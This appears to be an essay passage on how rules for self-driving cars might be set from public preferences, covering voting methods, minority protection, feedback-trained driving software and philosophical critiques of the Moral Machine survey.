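Cyclists are usually outnumbered by drivers, so it matters how often a minority gets its way. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined this for the averaging method. In their simplified model, everyone in the majority has one set of weights and everyone in the minority has another. We can picture the two sets as arrows that point in different directions. The wider the angle between them, the more often the groups disagree. The average is an arrow somewhere in between, and it decides the disputed cases:

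share of disputes the minority wins = angle between average and majority / angle between minority and majority

Suppose cyclists make up 30 per cent of the population. If they agree with drivers on half of all cases, the angle between the groups is 90 degrees and the cyclists win about 26 per cent of the disputes. If they agree on only a sixth of cases, the angle is 150 degrees and they win about 13 per cent. Under averaging, a minority therefore wins a smaller share of disputes the more it disagrees with everyone else.

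Averaging also rewards people for exaggerating. Drivers could report weights further from the cyclists' views than their own, so that the average equals the weights the drivers actually want. Feffer and colleagues found that there is sometimes no stable result, because one group can always gain by changing its answers. When there is one, the majority wins every dispute. Real groups are less uniform and would find it harder to coordinate, but a motoring or cycling club could easily tell its members how to answer.

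One alternative is to pick a voter at random and follow that person's views. Nobody has a reason to lie, and a 30 per cent minority wins 30 per cent of disputes on average. But it would be hard to tell an injured cyclist that the car had followed the opinion of a randomly chosen stranger. Taking the median of voters' answers is more promising when the rule sets a single number, such as a passing distance. Someone who wants 1.5 metres when the median is 1.2 gains nothing by asking for 3, because the median would still be 1.2.

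### Choosing what to permit

Regulators more often decide which kinds of driving to permit than which kind is best. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* addresses the question of what to permit by having voters rank the options and also say which ones they find acceptable. It gives three grounds for ruling an option out: too few people accept it, it imposes too much on a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

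The paper's preferred form of minority protection lets a group block an option if all its members find the option unacceptable and:

members of the group / people who accept the option > 1 − share of options that every member likes better

Suppose 100 people consider ten possible rules on overtaking, and the 20 cyclists among them all rank the rules in the same order. If the other 80 people accept every rule, the left side is 20/80 = 0.25, and the cyclists can block the two rules they like least. If only 60 people accept a particular rule, the left side rises to 0.33, and the cyclists can block that rule even if they rank it third from the bottom. A rule that fewer than half of the voters accept always fails.

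The researchers tried their methods on weights learned from Moral Machine data, in 60 trials, each with 137 voters and 100 possible policies. Every trial had at least one policy that counted as acceptable to all 137 voters. However, the researchers inferred which policies each voter could accept from that voter's weights, without asking the voters. In some trials, they treated a fixed share of each voter's highest-ranked policies as acceptable. A larger share makes unanimity easier to reach.

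The general approach suits driving rules well because a regulator could permit every manoeuvre that passes and let manufacturers choose among them. It would need a survey in which people state directly what they could accept.

### Training a car on people's preferences

Engineers can also skip the explicit weights and train driving software on people's choices, much as companies train chatbots. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, asked two people at a college to compare pairs of driving decisions in imagined crashes and pick the more ethical one. A program learned to predict their choices. Its predictions supplied 70 per cent of the reward used to train the driving software, and fixed safety constraints supplied the rest. The software then learned by trial and error whether staying on course, swerving left or swerving right earned the most reward.

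Mbrice and colleagues compared the result with a utilitarian standard, under which the car should always hit the fewest pedestrians. Software trained with the human feedback met this standard in 42.5 per cent of test crashes, compared with 90.3 per cent for software trained without it. In about half of the crashes, the software trained with feedback chose self-sacrifice over the fewest casualties. The researchers concluded that the two raters had rewarded heroism and that the software had learned to favour it from them.

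That may be partly right, but the same software never swerved left, although that was the utilitarian answer in half of the crashes. No familiar moral view favours right over left. The researchers also report that the program was overfitted to noise in the feedback, so some of the behaviour was probably a training fault. With only two raters, nobody can separate the fault from the raters' moral views. A regulator who can't inspect the software's weights could at least check that a car makes the same choice on a street and on its mirror image.

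### Whether popular answers should count

All these methods assume that people's answers should have some influence on the rule. The philosopher John Harris rejected this assumption and called the Moral Machine "useless". He compared it to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people what they would like the answer to be (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024, *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*). He objected that users gave instant, uninformed answers about matters that courts treat with great care. One example was an 1884 English case against two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy. Harris used it to argue that necessity is no defence to murder.

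Paulo and colleagues reply that legislators can change the law and may consult the public when they do. The sailors also acted in an emergency, whereas legislators can decide in advance how cars should behave. Research has found little evidence that the wording or order of questions affects philosophers' judgements less than other people's. This weakens the case for leaving the decision to experts, but a hasty answer can still be poorly informed.

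Krügel summarises objections from two other critics. Lundgren warned that people's preferences may be ethically bad, for example racist. Nyholm objected that surveys record which option people choose but not the arguments for and against each option, which ethics requires. Nyholm added that most respondents had little experience of self-driving cars and might change their minds once they had some. Researchers can now partly answer Nyholm by interviewing people in cities with driverless taxis about their reasons. Lundgren's objection is harder to answer, because a better survey may only measure a prejudice more accurately.

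In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) make a more basic objection. Even if most people think the car should swerve, it doesn't follow that it should. They reject a premise that could justify the inference, that machines ought to reflect human preferences, because people often cheat and whole societies have condoned slavery. Designers who leave offensive questions out of a survey, as the Moral Machine's designers left out race, are making an ethical choice that the survey can't justify.

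This is a convincing argument against copying a survey result straight into a rule. Surveys can still be useful, because an ethical principle can make facts about people relevant. For example, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker include respect for autonomy among their principles. If respecting cyclists' autonomy means not exposing them to dangers they would refuse to accept, a regulator has to find out which dangers they would refuse.

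### Testing public views against ethical theory

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, argue that governments should neither follow public preferences automatically nor ignore them. A preference for saving one's own ethnic group should count for nothing, however strong. But a government that ignored the public would have to rely on ethical theory, and the theories conflict. If a runaway tram will kill five people unless its driver steers it into one, utilitarians require the driver to steer, some deontologists forbid it, and a strict egalitarian should presumably toss a coin to give all six an equal chance. Relying on theory alone also risks "the tyranny of the unusual few", because the theories depend on the intuitions of a few philosophers.

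The proposed solution adapts the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person compares judgements about cases with general principles and revises either until they fit together. In the collective version, survey results supply some of the judgements. Policymakers discard answers that come from prejudice or bias, look for principles that fit the rest, and work out what else those principles imply.

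Suppose 70 per cent of people would let a car cross a solid line to give a cyclist room, but only 20 per cent would let it cross to save time. The principle "break a traffic rule only to protect somebody" fits both results. It also implies that the car may cross the line to keep away from a drunk person on the kerb. If most people reject that, policymakers must either revise the principle or find a reason to discount that judgement.

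Savulescu and colleagues would give public opinion more influence where reasonable people disagree than where ethicists largely agree. A survey could then help decide how long a passenger should wait behind a cyclist, but not whether people of different races matter equally. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare the procedure with referendums on healthcare. They argue that a referendum often gives a crude result that misses the reasons behind people's votes.

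The procedure gives a lot of power to whoever decides which answers are prejudiced. Savulescu and colleagues warn that policymakers might choose the ethical theories that suit their existing biases, and a committee using this procedure could do the same. Requiring the committee to publish every answer it set aside and explain why would make this harder.

### Compromise or shared reasons

Himmelreich (2020), in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, gives the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic. The risk of one turn is negligible, and an individual driver hardly thinks about it. But a company that programs a large fleet can expect a significant number of injuries from the same turn. The company is therefore deciding how much danger a whole population should face, which looks more like public policy than personal ethics.

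In an earlier paper, Himmelreich argued that society is unlikely to reach moral agreement on crash dilemmas and needs a compromise instead. On this view, self-driving cars pose "primarily a political problem, not a moral one". The philosopher Geoff Keeling objected that people could agree on something immoral. For example, a rule that let cars endanger an unpopular minority would be wrong even if a majority voted for it.

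*Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* (Brändle and Schmidt, 2021) looks for a middle position in Rawls's later work. Rawls thought that people in a free society will always hold different religions and philosophies, many of them reasonable. A law on self-driving cars is therefore not legitimate if only utilitarians, or only Catholics, could accept the reasons for it. It should start from moral commitments that all reasonable citizens share, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. The rights to life and bodily integrity are likely examples. Public debate then has to show which rule fits these commitments best.

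This differs from a compromise because the shared commitments are themselves moral, so they can rule out a popular but unjust law. Nobody has to adopt anyone else's philosophy. The American commissioners who agreed on recommendations for Catholic and humanist reasons came close to this, although they agreed on those particular recommendations more than on principles. Much depends on who counts as "reasonable", since a government could use the word to dismiss its critics. Brändle and Schmidt accept that some societies share fewer commitments than others, so the justified rule may vary between them.

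Agreement on verdicts may be enough for a narrow rule, such as a minimum passing distance. For cases that no survey covered, engineers also need to know which reasons to apply. People need to share some public reasons, such as protecting life and not shifting danger onto people who gain nothing from it, but they don't need to share an ethical theory. These reasons will often allow several rules, so people also need to agree on a procedure for choosing one, such as a vote in parliament.

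### Whether a car may favour children

Whether people want a self-driving car to save a child over an elderly person depends heavily on the options they are given. When Bigman and Gray made people choose between the two, 96.1 per cent wanted the car to save children. In their second study, people could also choose to ignore age, and only 38.8 per cent wanted to save the young while 61.1 per cent preferred to ignore age, as Paulo and colleagues report. A program that learned weights from the forced choices would favour children, but a regulator who required majority support in the second study would not allow this.

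A majority may also be a poor judge when it votes on its own safety. Paulo and colleagues imagine a population in which 70 per cent of people are elderly and vote to save the elderly. They would give a majority less say when its choice is against an identifiable group. Children are at a greater disadvantage than most minorities because they can't vote and seldom answer surveys. Even a minority veto would protect them only if somebody used it on their behalf.

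Ethical theory offers arguments for and against favouring children, including two from Harris. Savulescu, in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, describes Harris's "fair innings" argument, that society should help everyone reach a reasonable age, originally about 70 and perhaps now 80. On a simple reading, this favours a child over someone of 85 but not over someone of 40. Moral Machine users favoured children over ordinary adults too, so the argument supports only part of the public's preference. Harris also held that everyone wants the best chance of a long and good life and that justice requires treating these claims equally, which counts against favouring children at all.

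The preference for children is therefore harder to dismiss through reflective equilibrium than a preference for one's own ethnic group, because a serious principle partly supports it. Public reason doesn't settle the question either, because religious and secular citizens could accept both of Harris's arguments. Himmelreich's approach would leave the decision to politics, and German legislators have decided against weighing age.

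People who disagree about the crash could probably agree that children often misjudge traffic and that a car should slow down near them. Slowing down delays passengers slightly and doesn't put an older person in danger to protect a child. It is also compatible with the German ban, which applies only when a car can't avoid endangering one person or another.
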